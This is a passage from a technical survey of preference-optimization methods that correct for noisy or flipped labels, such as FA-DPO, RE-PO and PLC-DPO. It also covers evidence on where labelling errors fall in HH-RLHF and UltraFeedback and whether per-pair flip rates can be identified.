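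A filter that drops a fixed share of the pairs can drop too many. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the filter drops 20% of the pairs, at least half of the dropped pairs are correctly labelled. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and also try to reuse the prompts from dropped pairs. For each one, the model writes several new answers, and each new answer is paired, as the rejected response, with one of the two original answers. The candidate pair with the lowest loss is added to the dataset. This method needs no outside judge, but it assumes that the original answer is better than the model's own.

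ROPO's weights vary from pair to pair, but in their theory Liang and colleagues assume that every label flips with the same probability, which they call the standard assumption.

### RE-PO: the probability that a label is right

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the old crowdsourcing problem of learning from annotators of unknown reliability. It uses expectation–maximization, which here alternates between estimating whether each label is right and fitting a model to those estimates.

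Each annotator has a reliability, which is 1 minus that annotator's flip rate. In the expectation step, RE-PO computes w for every label with the formula given above. In the maximization step it trains the language model on

−w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

and sets each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels. In practice both steps happen batch by batch. The reliability starts at 0.9 and moves a tenth of the way towards each new batch's average. Cao and colleagues extend the method to losses other than DPO by defining p as σ of the reversed label's loss minus the given label's loss. For DPO this gives back the usual p.

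The gradient weight of the RE-PO loss is w(1 − p) − (1 − w)p, which is again w − p. Each training step is therefore the same as a step on the mixture likelihood with ε equal to 1 minus the reliability. Whether RE-PO has a pair-specific flip rate depends on the data. Cao and colleagues use UltraFeedback-based datasets that do not identify annotators, so the researchers attribute all the labels to a single virtual annotator. In that setting, RE-PO applied to DPO is the uniform mixture likelihood with one ε estimated during training, and w differs between pairs only because p does.

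Cao and colleagues also train on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 identified people. Here the flip rate varies by person, but each person has the same rate on easy pairs as on hard ones.

The defense of the virtual annotator is that a pool of annotators has an average reliability. This is sound if annotators receive pairs at random and their errors do not depend on the content. If less careful annotators see more of the hard pairs, the flip rate depends on the pair, and an average does not capture that variation.

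In one example from Cao and colleagues, a prompt asks the model to classify a text about a South Korean film by giving only the number of its topic category. Both responses begin with the correct number, 13, and add an explanation. The rejected response stops there, while the chosen one then makes up more exercises and answers several of them wrongly. RE-PO gives this label a w of about 0.037. If the reliability was still near 0.9, the model's p was about 0.004, which makes the gradient weight about 0.03, compared with 0.996 under DPO. Cao and colleagues picked the pair because its w was low, so it is weak evidence of how often a low w marks a bad label.

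As long as the reliability is above ½, w is larger than p, so the net push is still towards the given label, however weak. Their further claim that a low w turns the direction of training towards the true preference therefore does not follow from the algebra. RE-PO reduces the film pair's influence almost to zero but does not reverse it.

### γ-PO: a target for each pair

Sun and colleagues aim mainly at near ties. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a fixed target margin γ, which it subtracts from the reward difference before computing the loss. This asks the chosen response to win by a certain amount and not merely to win. Sun and colleagues' method, γ-PO, gives each pair its own target:

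L_γ-PO = −log σ(m − γᵢ)

The method chooses the targets γᵢ by minimising the same loss plus a penalty. Lowering a target always lowers the loss, most of all for pairs with small or negative margins, so those pairs get the lowest targets. The penalty prevents a collapse by keeping each target's share of the total close to equal.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the idea with two pairs of answers to a question about relieving stress at work. In the first pair, weekend hikes have a reward of 0.9 and stretching during breaks has 0.8. In the second, talking to friends or family has 0.8 and drinking more alcohol has 0.1. With a fixed target γ of 0.5, the gradient weight σ(γ − m), where m is the difference in reward, is 0.60 for the hiking pair and 0.45 for the alcohol pair, so the doubtful comparison counts for more. If γ-PO moved the targets to 0.3 and 0.7 (invented values), the weights would be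 0.55 and 0.50.

This evens out the influence of clear and ambiguous pairs, but does little about a reversed label. The penalty treats the targets as shares of a total, so they cannot be negative, and a pair's gradient weight never falls below what it would be with no target. For the DPO version at p = 0.1, the weight is at least 0.9.

Sun and colleagues argue that γ-PO amounts to label smoothing with a larger ε for ambiguous pairs. (They attribute the smoothing formula to rDPO, but it is cDPO's.) The connection is loose, because their approximation requires the change in the target to be small compared with the margin, which fails near a tie. The approximation also matches the two losses' values but not their gradients. Taken literally, it gives a negative ε to any pair with a positive margin and a target below the standard one. Lower targets do weaken the push to widen the margin on ambiguous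 pairs, as smoothing does, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

Cho and colleagues propose PLC-DPO (posterior label correction), which reinforces labels that look clean, reverses those that look flipped, and keeps the margin small where the answers look tied. They argue that filtering wastes information, since a flipped pair is as useful as a clean one once the flip is detected. Reversing labels is also riskier than filtering them, because reversing a correct label adds false evidence as well as losing the true evidence.

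The method starts by standardising the margin:

z = (m − μ) / s

where μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the margins in training. It then computes three scores:

- clean: log a_clean + z/τ_dir
- flip: log a_flip − z/τ_dir
- tie: log a_tie − |z|/τ_tie

The constants a are initial weights, the same for every pair. Cho and colleagues use a preset for their main experiments in which τ_dir is 0.55 and τ_tie is 1.15. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the total gives three shares that add up to 1. Cho and colleagues say that these shares are not calibrated probabilities.

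The method then adds three losses, weighted by the shares. The clean loss is −log p, the flip loss is −log(1 − p), and the tie loss is log(1 + e^|m|), which grows as the margin moves away from zero. The method treats the shares as constants when it computes gradients, so the model can't lower its loss by relabelling its own data.

A confidence gate decides how much of this blend replaces the DPO loss. The gate is

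C = [(largest share − 1/3) / (2/3)]^0.8

which is 0 when the three shares are equal and 1 when a single share takes everything. The blend gets a proportion 0.85C of the total loss and DPO keeps the rest. For the first 7% of training the method uses DPO alone, and a schedule then raises the cap to 0.85.

### One contradicted label, two methods

If a pair has a margin of −2.2, the model assigns the labeled preference a probability of only p = 0.1, and the DPO weight is 0.9.

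Suppose that a model trained with FA-DPO assigns the labelled preference a probability of 10%. Suppose also that the constant ω₀ alone would give a flip rate of 10%, but the length of the two answers raises it to 30%. The label then has a 21% chance of being right, and the gradient weight is that chance minus the model's probability, 0.21 − 0.10 = 0.11. At a flip rate of 10%, the weight would be 0.4. If the features raised the flip rate to 80%, the weight would be −0.07, a slight push against the label.

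For PLC-DPO, let the running mean be 0.8 and the standard deviation 1.5, so z = −2. Cho and colleagues do not publish the initial weights, and this example assumes that they are equal. The flip share comes out at 99.5%, the gate at 0.99 and the blend's proportion at 0.845. The blend pushes against the label with a weight of about 0.095, and the remaining DPO loss pushes towards it with 0.9. The net weight is

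0.155 × 0.9 − 0.845 × 0.095 = 0.06

So the cap makes the pair still push very slightly towards its label, even though the method is almost certain to class it as flipped. The DPO loss pushes hardest when the model contradicts the label, while the flip loss pushes little because the model already favours the opposite order. If the flip share were exactly 1, PLC-DPO would be the same as cDPO with the label reversed and ε = 0.15, and the net weight would be 0.15 − p, which is zero at p = 0.15. With the same running mean and standard deviation, a milder contradiction, at p = 0.3, does produce a small reversal, with a weight of −0.03.

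Changing the initial weights to 80% clean, 10% flip and 10% tie barely alters the first result, which becomes 0.07. The initial weights matter much more for ordinary pairs. Because z measures the margin relative to the average, a label can count as evidence of a flip even when the model gives the labelled order a probability slightly above one half. At a margin of 0.35, for example, that probability is 0.59, but z is −0.3. The flip share is then 56% with equal initial weights and 24% with the 80–10–10 split. The gate reduces the effect of such uncertain cases.

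Standardising also moves the peak of the tie state's score from a margin of zero to the average margin. With equal initial weights, this score is never the largest of the three. Cho and colleagues still found larger tie shares on UltraFeedback pairs whose answers had close scores than on pairs with a wide gap.

FA-DPO can treat a label as unreliable because the model's predictions contradict many labels on similar pairs, whereas PLC-DPO uses only how the pair's own margin compares with those of other pairs.

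### Weights that another network learns

Other methods use a second model to determine the form of the correction. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) describes two earlier examples. MetaPO weights pairs by how their margins change during training and how far the model has moved from its reference. The other combines measures of consistency, difficulty and confidence. These methods usually need a small set of reliable labels to train the weighting network.

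Qu and colleagues first work out what ideal weights would do. If the true preference for the better answer is 0.9 and flipped labels reduce it to 0.82, the odds fall from 9 to about 4.6. Weighting the labels that favour the better answer about twice as heavily as the others restores the original odds. If the right weights can be found, they can undo any flip rate, including one that varies with the pair and with which answer is better.

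Their method, PACMR-DPO, searches for them without clean labels. A small network takes the difference and the sum of the two implicit rewards as input and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. The method trains the language model for one step with these weights, then adjusts the network so that the updated model keeps the same preference when the prompt is machine-translated into Chinese and back into English.

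A model can be consistent in this way without having correct preferences. For example, a model that always prefers the longer answer would pass the test, because the translation changes only the prompt.

### Varying rates and varying weights

The methods share a label, but they vary different things.

| Method | Flip rate assumed | What varies from pair to pair | When the net push reverses the label |
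|---|---|---|---|
| FA-DPO | Estimated from the pair's features | Flip rate, and through it the weight | Estimated rate above ½ |
| ROPO | Uniform | Weight, including zero for dropped pairs | Never |
| RE-PO | One per annotator, or one for the dataset | Weight | Estimated rate above ½ |
| γ-PO | None | Target margin | Never |
| PLC-DPO | None, but the same initial weights for all pairs | Mix of clean, flip and tie losses | Large flip share and p above about 0.15 |
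| PACMR-DPO | Pair-specific in theory, not estimated | Weight | Never |

Of the six methods, only FA-DPO estimates a flip rate from the content of the pair. The uniform mixture likelihood shows that weighting pairs by p alone is compatible with a uniform flip rate, the assumption that Xu and colleagues reject. So if ROPO or single-annotator RE-PO beats cDPO or rDPO, the result favours one way of handling doubtful labels over another, but it isn't evidence that flip rates vary between pairs.

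Such weights also treat any two pairs with the same margin the same way. If two labels contradict the margin equally, but one is for a pair of short, clear answers and the other is for a pair of long, tangled ones, only a noise rate that varies by pair can distinguish them.

### The missing control

One more run of FA-DPO would test whether the varying rate helps. With the six feature coefficients fixed at zero and the constant ω₀ left free, FA-DPO becomes the uniform mixture likelihood with an estimated rate. If everything else stayed the same, including the warm-up, the alternating updates and the learning rate, any difference between the two runs would come from the features.

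Xu and colleagues do not report such a run. They compare FA-DPO with DPO, SimPO, ROPO, cDPO and rDPO. Most of the difference between cDPO and FA-DPO can come from the form of the loss. On the contradicted pair with p = 0.1, cDPO at ε = 0.1 has a gradient weight of 0.8. Switching to the mixture likelihood at the same ε halves the weight to 0.4, and raising ε to 0.3 for this pair, as in the example above, lowers it further to 0.11. More than half of the total reduction therefore comes from the loss rather than the pair-specific rate. This calculation covers a single pair and does not measure the quality of the trained models, but it shows how a comparison with cDPO could attribute an effect of the loss to the features.

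ROPO is a closer comparison because it also discounts contradicted labels. But it filters the data, generates new pairs and uses a different formula, so a gap between ROPO and FA-DPO has several possible causes.

With one virtual annotator, RE-PO becomes the uniform mixture likelihood, so Cao and colleagues have in effect trained language models with that likelihood. Their baselines include label smoothing and rDPO, so their study tests the loss with the rate held uniform. They do not include FA-DPO, and Xu and colleagues do not include RE-PO. Cho and colleagues compare PLC-DPO with RE-PO, and also run their own method without the flip state, the tie state or the standardised margin. That is a more careful attempt to find out which part accounts for the results. But PLC-DPO has no flip rate to hold constant, so even these runs can't show whether a rate that depends on the pair's content is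 better than a single well-chosen rate.

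## Where the errors in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback fall

A flip rate that varies by pair is useful only if natural errors are more common in some kinds of pair than in others, and if those pairs can be identified from the prompt or responses. Neither HH-RLHF nor UltraFeedback has a list of its errors. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data, but judges them only by the resulting models because there is no ground truth for which labels are correct. To locate errors, researchers relabel the pairs, mostly with reward models, and treat disagreement with the original label as a sign of a possible error.

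### Two committees of reward models

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different order. It defines a pair's preference strength as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, averaged over the ten models. Preference strength was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had been trained on those labels.

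One of their examples is a request for the singer Demi Lovato's home address. The chosen response refuses, the rejected one offers an address, and the strength is 9.16. In another, a user wants help with a running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, the rejected one asks what kind of program the user wants, and the strength is 0.003.

As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation set, which they sorted by strength and divided into groups of 500. GPT-4's labels matched 95.6% of the original labels in the strongest group, 54.4% where strength was near zero, and 16.4% in the weakest group, where the ensemble contradicted the original labels most strongly.

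Wang and colleagues also split the training pairs into ten groups by strength and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two weakest groups did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. The sorting makes this almost inevitable, so the experiment is less informative than it looks. The weakest groups consist of labels that contradict what the ensemble learned from the rest, so a model trained on them learns the opposite, whether the labels were slips, minority tastes or the ordinary disagreement that the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

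An ensemble trained on HH-RLHF can also learn the dataset's systematic errors. To avoid this, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, used eight outside reward models with high scores on RewardBench, a benchmark for such models. They counted how many of the eight agreed with each HH-RLHF label:

| Models that agree with the label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
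|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All eight | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Most of the committee disagrees with 25.8% of the labels, close to Wang and colleagues' figure, but the whole committee disagrees with only 7.1%. In one pair from that 7.1%, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests talking to the dog to find out what it needs, while the rejected one recommends a large dog bed and some toys.

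Three members of Yeh and colleagues' lab then relabelled 160 pairs, 40 from each row of the table. Unlike the original workers, they could answer that both responses were good or that both were bad. Generally, the more reward models agreed with a label, the more often the annotators' majority verdict did too. Overall, they preferred the rejected response in 25% of the pairs and called both responses bad in another 25%. These percentages are not estimates for the whole dataset, because a quarter of the sample came from the 7% of pairs on which no model agreed with the label.

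The annotators' notes help to explain the disagreements. Yeh and colleagues looked at the pairs where all eight models and most of the annotators opposed the original label, and attributed 64% of them to plain mistakes. Most of the others involved two bad responses or a matter of taste. If the same proportion held for the whole group, plain mistakes in it would make up at most 4.5% of HH-RLHF. (That leaves out any mistakes in the other three groups, and the sample is tiny.)

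Where the three annotators disagreed among themselves, however, Yeh and colleagues attributed only 2% of cases to mistakes by the original workers. They attributed 28% to subjective requests, 29% to different criteria, and 37% to different thresholds, such as how bad an answer has to be to count as bad.

### From 6% to 39%

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest error estimate for HH-RLHF. It used the software library Cleanlab to flag 38.97% of the dataset's samples as potentially mislabelled, against 6.09% for UltraFeedback. Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a classifier that has not trained on that example. It flags the label when the classifier is confident in a different one, relative to its usual confidence in that class.

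These percentages probably refer to single responses, not pairs. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs that Yeh and Li list. This suggests that each response was a separate sample, labelled good if the worker chose it and bad if not. If a worker correctly picks the less bad of two bad responses, the chosen response still looks mislabelled when judged alone.

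This could produce very many flags. Suppose every comparison is correct and the quality of each response is drawn independently from the same distribution. Both responses are then below the median in a quarter of pairs and above it in another quarter. Each of these pairs contains one response whose label doesn't match its quality, so a quarter of all responses look mislabelled in a dataset with no errors. If paired responses tend to be similar in quality, the share rises towards half. Cleanlab would not flag all of these responses, because it flags only confident disagreements with the label, but 38.97% cannot be read as a flip rate.

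UltraFeedback doesn't have this problem, because GPT-4 scored every response separately. Pan and colleagues label a response positive if its overall score is above the median, and a classifier can learn that kind of label from single responses. Across the datasets they examined, the estimates are between 1.4% and 6.1% for the three with a score for each response, but 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP, which both record comparisons. The gap between HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback may therefore have more to do with the type of label than with how careful the labellers were.

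A test on pairs gives a much higher figure for UltraFeedback. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored both responses in each pair with FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rejected response scored higher in 20–30% of pairs. They found similar rates in three other datasets, and suggest that some choices were arbitrary or between nearly identical answers.

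The estimates for the two datasets, with what each one counts, are:

| Dataset | Relabeller | What counts as doubtful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Eight outside reward models (Yeh and colleagues) | No model agrees | 7.1% |
| HH-RLHF | The same eight models | At most three agree | 25.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF (Wang and colleagues) | The average favours the rejected response | About 25% |
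| HH-RLHF | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) | A classifier confidently contradicts the label, probably of a single response | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) | A classifier confidently contradicts the label of a single response | 6.1% |
| UltraFeedback | FsfairX (Djuhera and colleagues) | The rejected response scores higher | 20–30% |

Near ties explain much of the difference between the two UltraFeedback estimates. The FsfairX estimate counts a disagreement whenever the rejected response scores higher, however small the margin, whereas Cleanlab counts only confident contradictions. About 31% of UltraFeedback pairs are near ties by Xu and colleagues' measure. If a relabeller agreed with half of the labels on those pairs and 90% of the rest, it would disagree with 22% overall, and near ties would account for more than two-thirds of the disagreements.

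Liang and colleagues define noise as incorrect or ambiguous preferences and cite earlier studies that put it at 20–40%. Using such a figure as ε counts ties as flips. A uniform flip rate of 25% would mean that even the clearest comparisons have a one-in-four chance of being reversed, which none of these studies supports.

It is also uncertain whether HH-RLHF has more wrong labels than UltraFeedback. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models make less certain predictions on HH-RLHF. Flipping labels in UltraFeedback pushes predictions towards 50%, so the paper suggests that HH-RLHF may have more noise. That is reasonable, but predictions would also be less certain if the answers in HH-RLHF's pairs were closer in quality. Labels favour the better answer 70% of the time whether the true preference is 0.7 with no flips or 0.9 with a 25% flip rate.

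### What several labels per pair can show

Having several people label the same pair should make it easier to tell errors from ties. But the figure that papers usually report, how often two annotators agree, says little about where the disagreements fall. As mentioned above, Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of pairs. There are at least two ways to get that figure:

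- Every pair has a better answer, and each annotator independently misses it 24.5% of the time.
- About 26% of pairs are so clear that everyone agrees, and the other 74% are coin tosses.

Only the first would suit a uniform correction.

A third annotator would not help to tell the two cases apart. If each annotator must pick one of the two answers, and two annotators agree with probability a, three will be unanimous with probability (3a − 1)/2, which is 44.5% in both cases. A fourth annotator would help, because four annotators would split evenly on 21% of pairs in the first case and 28% in the second. The options given to annotators also matter. Yeh and colleagues let annotators say that both responses were bad, which revealed ties that a forced choice would have hidden.

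MultiPref, which has labels from 227 identified people, also has several labels per pair. Cho and colleagues sort its pairs into three groups: those with unanimous labels, those with divergent labels, and those that most annotators called a tie. The share of pairs that PLC-DPO treats as ties rises from each group to the next. Yeh and colleagues' annotators, like those in *Diverging Preferences*, often disagree over form and taste: whether an answer should be concise or detailed, whether its tone should be formal or casual, and whether it should answer a vague question directly or ask for clarification first.

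Length and style therefore affect how often people disagree, but this doesn't show that long answers cause more mistakes, as Xu and colleagues suppose they do. People can disagree because some prefer shorter answers, without anyone having misread anything. A test of the claim would have to measure mistakes separately from differences in preference, for example by asking the same annotators again, and compare the mistake rates for long and short answers.

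### Do errors cluster, or only ties?

In Wang and colleagues' results, GPT-4 rejected 84% of the labels in the weakest group and only 4% in the strongest, which suggests but does not prove that errors are concentrated. Wang and colleagues consider traditional methods for noisy labels a poor fit for preference data because those methods usually assume that errors do not depend on the example.

However, a constant flip rate would produce an equally steep gradient. Suppose every label has a 10% chance of being reversed, and a good model gives one response a 99% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the label is 92% likely to be wrong if it favours the other response, but only 0.1% likely to be wrong if it favours the same one. The preference strength already takes the label into account, so it can be used to find errors that occurred at random. FA-DPO makes the stronger assumption that the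 prompt and the two responses help to predict an error before anyone looks at the label.

Comparing helpfulness and harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF is a better test, because the type of pair is known in advance. Most of the committee disagrees with 39% of the labels on harmlessness pairs but only 21% on helpfulness pairs. Nearly all of this difference comes from pairs where one to three models agree with the label. Plain mistakes are most likely where no model agrees with the label, which happens on 8.0% of harmlessness pairs and 6.8% of helpfulness pairs.

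Yeh and colleagues' annotators often called both responses bad in harmlessness pairs, especially where the committee was divided. The original workers and the reward models had to choose one anyway. So ties are concentrated in a recognizable part of HH-RLHF, while slips may be spread fairly evenly between that part and the rest, though they could still cluster within each.

Other datasets also suggest that how often reward models disagree with the labels depends on how easy the comparison is. Djuhera and colleagues found that FsfairX agreed more often with the labels in a dataset of programming answers, where a syntax error or a missing feature can show which answer is better. Yeh and Li examined 50 HelpSteer2 pairs whose labels most of their six reward models rejected, and 50 pairs that they kept. Many of the rejected pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a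 request for product descriptions without any product data. The responses to such prompts were usually generic or made up, so an annotator would have little reason to prefer one over the other.

If the errors cluster mostly in ties, the case for a pair-specific flip rate is weaker, because even plain DPO can learn a small margin for close pairs if it sees enough similar ones. A pair-specific flip rate would help more with pairs that have a clear winner but that annotators often get wrong. Pairs in which a fluent answer contains false figures, as in the election example, are plausibly of this kind, and their flip rate could even exceed ½.

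A direct test would fit two models of error to some of the re-annotated pairs, one with a constant error rate and one with a rate that depends on the pair's features, then compare how well they predict errors in the remaining pairs. The re-annotation studies described here measure where disagreement falls but do not report such a comparison.

Yeh and colleagues' table allows a crude version of this comparison, using rejection by most of the committee as a proxy for error. Predicting the same 25.8% rejection rate for every pair gives an average log loss, the usual penalty for inaccurate probabilities, of 0.571. Using separate rates for helpfulness and harmlessness pairs lowers it to 0.555, about 3%. With around 160,000 pairs, the difference is far too large to be chance, but knowing the type of pair barely improves the prediction for any single label. More detailed features might improve it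 further.

### When the relabeller is wrong

The main objection to all these estimates is that disagreement with a relabeller does not prove the original label wrong. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models may not match human preferences. Cui and colleagues report that a reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted human choices in four other datasets with an average accuracy of 66.8%. Auditing those datasets with that model would cast doubt on about a third of the human labels, however careful the annotators had been.

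Adding relabellers helps only if they make different mistakes. If eight reward models each had a 25% chance of misjudging a correctly labelled pair, all eight would be wrong on about one pair in 65,000 if their errors were independent, and on one in four if their errors always coincided. The real rate is somewhere between these, and probably not close to the independent figure, because reward models often learn from the same data. Yeh and colleagues mention UltraFeedback as a typical training set for the kind of model they used. Auditing UltraFeedback with such models is therefore also risky, since they may have learned GPT-4's preferences from the scores in that dataset.

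The best reply is that different kinds of relabellers agree about the extreme cases. Wang and colleagues' ensemble was trained only on the HH-RLHF preference labels, yet GPT-4 rejected most of the labels that the ensemble contradicted most strongly. Yeh and colleagues' annotators also tended to reject labels that contradicted the judgments of all eight outside models. These annotators were reward-model researchers who knew the dataset, so they were not neutral, but they could see when an answer ignored the question. For labels like the one on the dog's Christmas present, a mistake is by far the simplest explanation.

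That reply does not apply to close pairs, where the relabellers disagree with each other. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's choices on HH-RLHF with the majority vote of six reward models. In a sample of 100 pairs on which GPT-4o and the majority disagreed, the usual reason was that the responses were of similar quality. When both responses were harmful, GPT-4o's choice was close to random. Yeh and Li also found that removing doubtful pairs generally produced better models than flipping their labels, partly because some of the doubtful labels were correct.

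Shared biases are a bigger problem for locating errors than for counting them. A relabeller that favours long answers will disagree most with labels that favour short ones. The apparent errors will then depend on length even if the original annotators erred at random, and a pair-specific model fitted to those apparent errors will learn the relabeller's bias. Human relabellers pose the same kind of risk, because they have their own preferences. The evidence would be stronger if the same features predicted disagreement with several relabellers known to have different biases, and if those relabellers could call a tie.

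## Can a pair's error probability be learned from one label?

If natural flip rates vary from pair to pair, a method such as FA-DPO must estimate them while also learning which answers people prefer, using the same data with only one label per pair. When a label contradicts the model, either the label or the model could be wrong.

### Many explanations for the same labels

It would not be enough to know exactly how often annotators favour one answer. With a true preference p and a flip rate ε, they favour it with probability

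q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

This equation has two unknowns, p and the flip rate ε. A q of 0.7 fits p = 0.7 with no flips, p = 0.75 with a flip rate of 10%, and p = 0.9 with a flip rate of 25%. The correct margin for the pair is 0.85 without flips and 2.2 with a flip rate of 25%. If ε is below ½, the labels give only an upper limit on it, which is the share of the less common label, here 30%.

*Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2023) gives a similar example for ordinary classification, where the two classes can have different error rates. If the true class is certain and 30% of labels are wrong, 70% of the labels name that class. The share is also 70% if the class has a probability of only 0.7 and labels are wrong 10% of the time when it is the true class and 23.3% of the time when it is not.

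Estimating p and q together does not solve the problem. According to *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021), a joint fit will recover q given enough data, but it is not guaranteed to recover p without the true error rates.

A flip rate above ½ also reverses the observed order of the two answers. With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.6, labels favour the better answer only 44% of the time. This reversal is undetectable from the labels alone, because the same 44% could come from p = 0.44 with no flips, or from p = 0.2 with a flip rate of 40%. In general, replacing p by 1 − p and ε by 1 − ε leaves q unchanged. Liu and colleagues point out that an 80% error rate is equivalent to a 20% one in this way, and that capping the rate at 50% rules out one of the two.

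Nishimori and colleagues assume such a cap, and the argument that flips preserve order depends on it. But the cap also excludes the pairs whose labels ought to be reversed, for which a pair-specific rate would be most useful. Suppose 56% of annotators choose the fluent answer with the false figures in the pair about the US election. The same labels could arise because 80% of informed readers would prefer the honest apology and annotators get this wrong 60% of the time, or because readers slightly prefer the fluent answer.

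### What more labels would add

Liu and colleagues prove that three independent labels for the same example are necessary and sufficient to identify its error rates, up to swapping the two classes. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) gives a rule of 2C − 1 labels for C classes, which is also three for two classes. Both results allow a different error rate for each class. If flips have the same probability ε in both directions, two labels are enough, because they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which depends only on ε.

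Here, "identify" means that the frequencies of all possible label combinations would determine the error rates. Measuring one pair's flip rate would still require many triples of labels, from that pair or from pairs that resemble it, rather than a single triple.

The theorem also assumes that all labels for an example share one true answer, which fits preference data badly. The Bradley–Terry model lets people disagree without anyone being wrong, so each label from a new person favours the first answer with probability q, independently of the others. A thousand such labels would pin down q and still leave p and ε unknown. To separate slips from preferences, the same person has to judge the pair more than once, since the preference should stay the same while the slips vary:

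| True preference p | Flip rate ε | Labels favour the first answer | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0% | 70% | 42% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 70% | 42% | 18% |
| 0.90 | 25% | 70% | 42% | 37.5% |
| 0.10 | 75% | 70% | 42% | 37.5% |

Asking twice separates the first three rows, but not the last two, which are mirror images. It also misses mistakes that people repeat. A crowdworker who believes the false election figures will probably still believe them the second time, so the error looks like a preference. Only someone who knows the right figures could find it.

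### Clean labels or stronger assumptions

A small set of carefully checked labels would make a pair's error probability much easier to estimate. If 10% of labels are wrong, rechecking 1,000 random pairs would turn up about 100 errors, enough for a rough fit of the seven parameters in FA-DPO's flip model. The estimates would still depend on whose judgement counts as correct.

Im and Grigas (2023) prove in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that noisy examples alone cannot guarantee a reliable classifier when the noise may depend on the example in any way. In the worst case, some error remains in proportion to the average noise rate, and ordinary training with no correction already achieves the best possible guarantee. This supports plain DPO, but only to a limited extent, because the worst case places the errors where they do the most damage, and real annotators'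 errors are unlikely to fall that way. Any correction that improves on ordinary training does so because its assumptions about the errors are roughly true.

A uniform flip rate is one such assumption, and it puts an upper limit on ε. If annotators favour one answer 97% of the time in some recognisable kind of pair, ε can be at most 3% for the whole dataset (again assuming that it is below ½). If people would be unanimous about those pairs without flips, ε is exactly 3%. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska et al., 2013) uses a weaker condition of this type. It assumes that most labels are correct and limits how similar the two classes can be, then proves that the only possible explanation is the one that attributes as much as possible to noise. For preference data that could be a mistake, because real disagreement about even the clearest pairs would count as error.

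When flip rates differ between examples, similar examples can sometimes supply the missing labels. Liu and colleagues assume that an example and its two nearest neighbours share the same true label and the same error rates, so their labels can be treated as three labels for one example. They cite measurements in which over 99% of examples shared a true label with both neighbours when the features came from clean training, and about 80% did with weaker features.

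Features of the example can also replace additional labels. Liu and colleagues show that one label per example is enough to learn the error rates of a group of examples that share them, if there are at least as many suitable features as classes, so two for a preference pair. Each feature must carry information about the true label, and the features must be independent of each other given that label. If the group memberships are unknown, even two groups of pairs require seven features.

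The six features that Xu and colleagues use in FA-DPO do not meet these conditions. Their values do not depend on the order of the two responses, so if that order is random, they cannot indicate which response is better. They can be used to group pairs that might have similar flip rates, but they cannot replace the missing labels.

Sorting pairs this way reveals less than it seems to. Suppose labels favour the better answer 80% of the time when both responses are short and 70% when both are long. At least three explanations fit:

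- True preferences are 0.8 everywhere, and flip rates are 0% for short pairs and 17% for long ones.
- True preferences are 0.875 everywhere, and flip rates are 10% and 23%.
- There are no flips, and long answers are simply closer in quality.

To conclude that long pairs have more flipped labels, one must assume that true preferences are equally strong for long and short pairs. Even then, the data determine only how the two flip rates are related, not the value of either.

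The Bradley–Terry model supplies a little more information, because the probabilities of preferring A to B and B to C determine the probability of preferring A to C. In the earlier example, the first two were 0.6 and 0.9, so the third was 0.931. Flipping 10% of labels changes these to 0.58, 0.82 and 0.845. Without flips, a Bradley–Terry model with the same first two probabilities would predict 0.863 for A over C. The gap is evidence of flips, but it is under two percentage points, and detecting it at two standard errors would take about 3,500 labels on each of the three comparisons. A real departure from the Bradley–Terry model could also produce a gap of that size.

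### FA-DPO's two theorems

Xu and colleagues prove that the FA-DPO loss on flipped data has the same minimum as the DPO loss on clean data. They use each pair's true flip probability in the loss and assume that none of these probabilities equals ½. The proof therefore shows that the correction is right when the flip probabilities are accurate, as expected from the mixture likelihood.

A separate theorem shows that gradient descent quickly finds the parameters of the flip model, provided the language model already gives the true preference probabilities. The flip probabilities must also follow the assumed logistic form, the features must not be redundant, and the starting point must be close to the correct parameters. The proof also requires every p to be at least some fixed distance from ½, which excludes near ties. This condition is reasonable because labels on near ties carry little information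 about ε. At a flip rate of 10%, a label on a pair with p = 0.9 carries about 26 times as much information about ε as one on a pair with p = 0.6.

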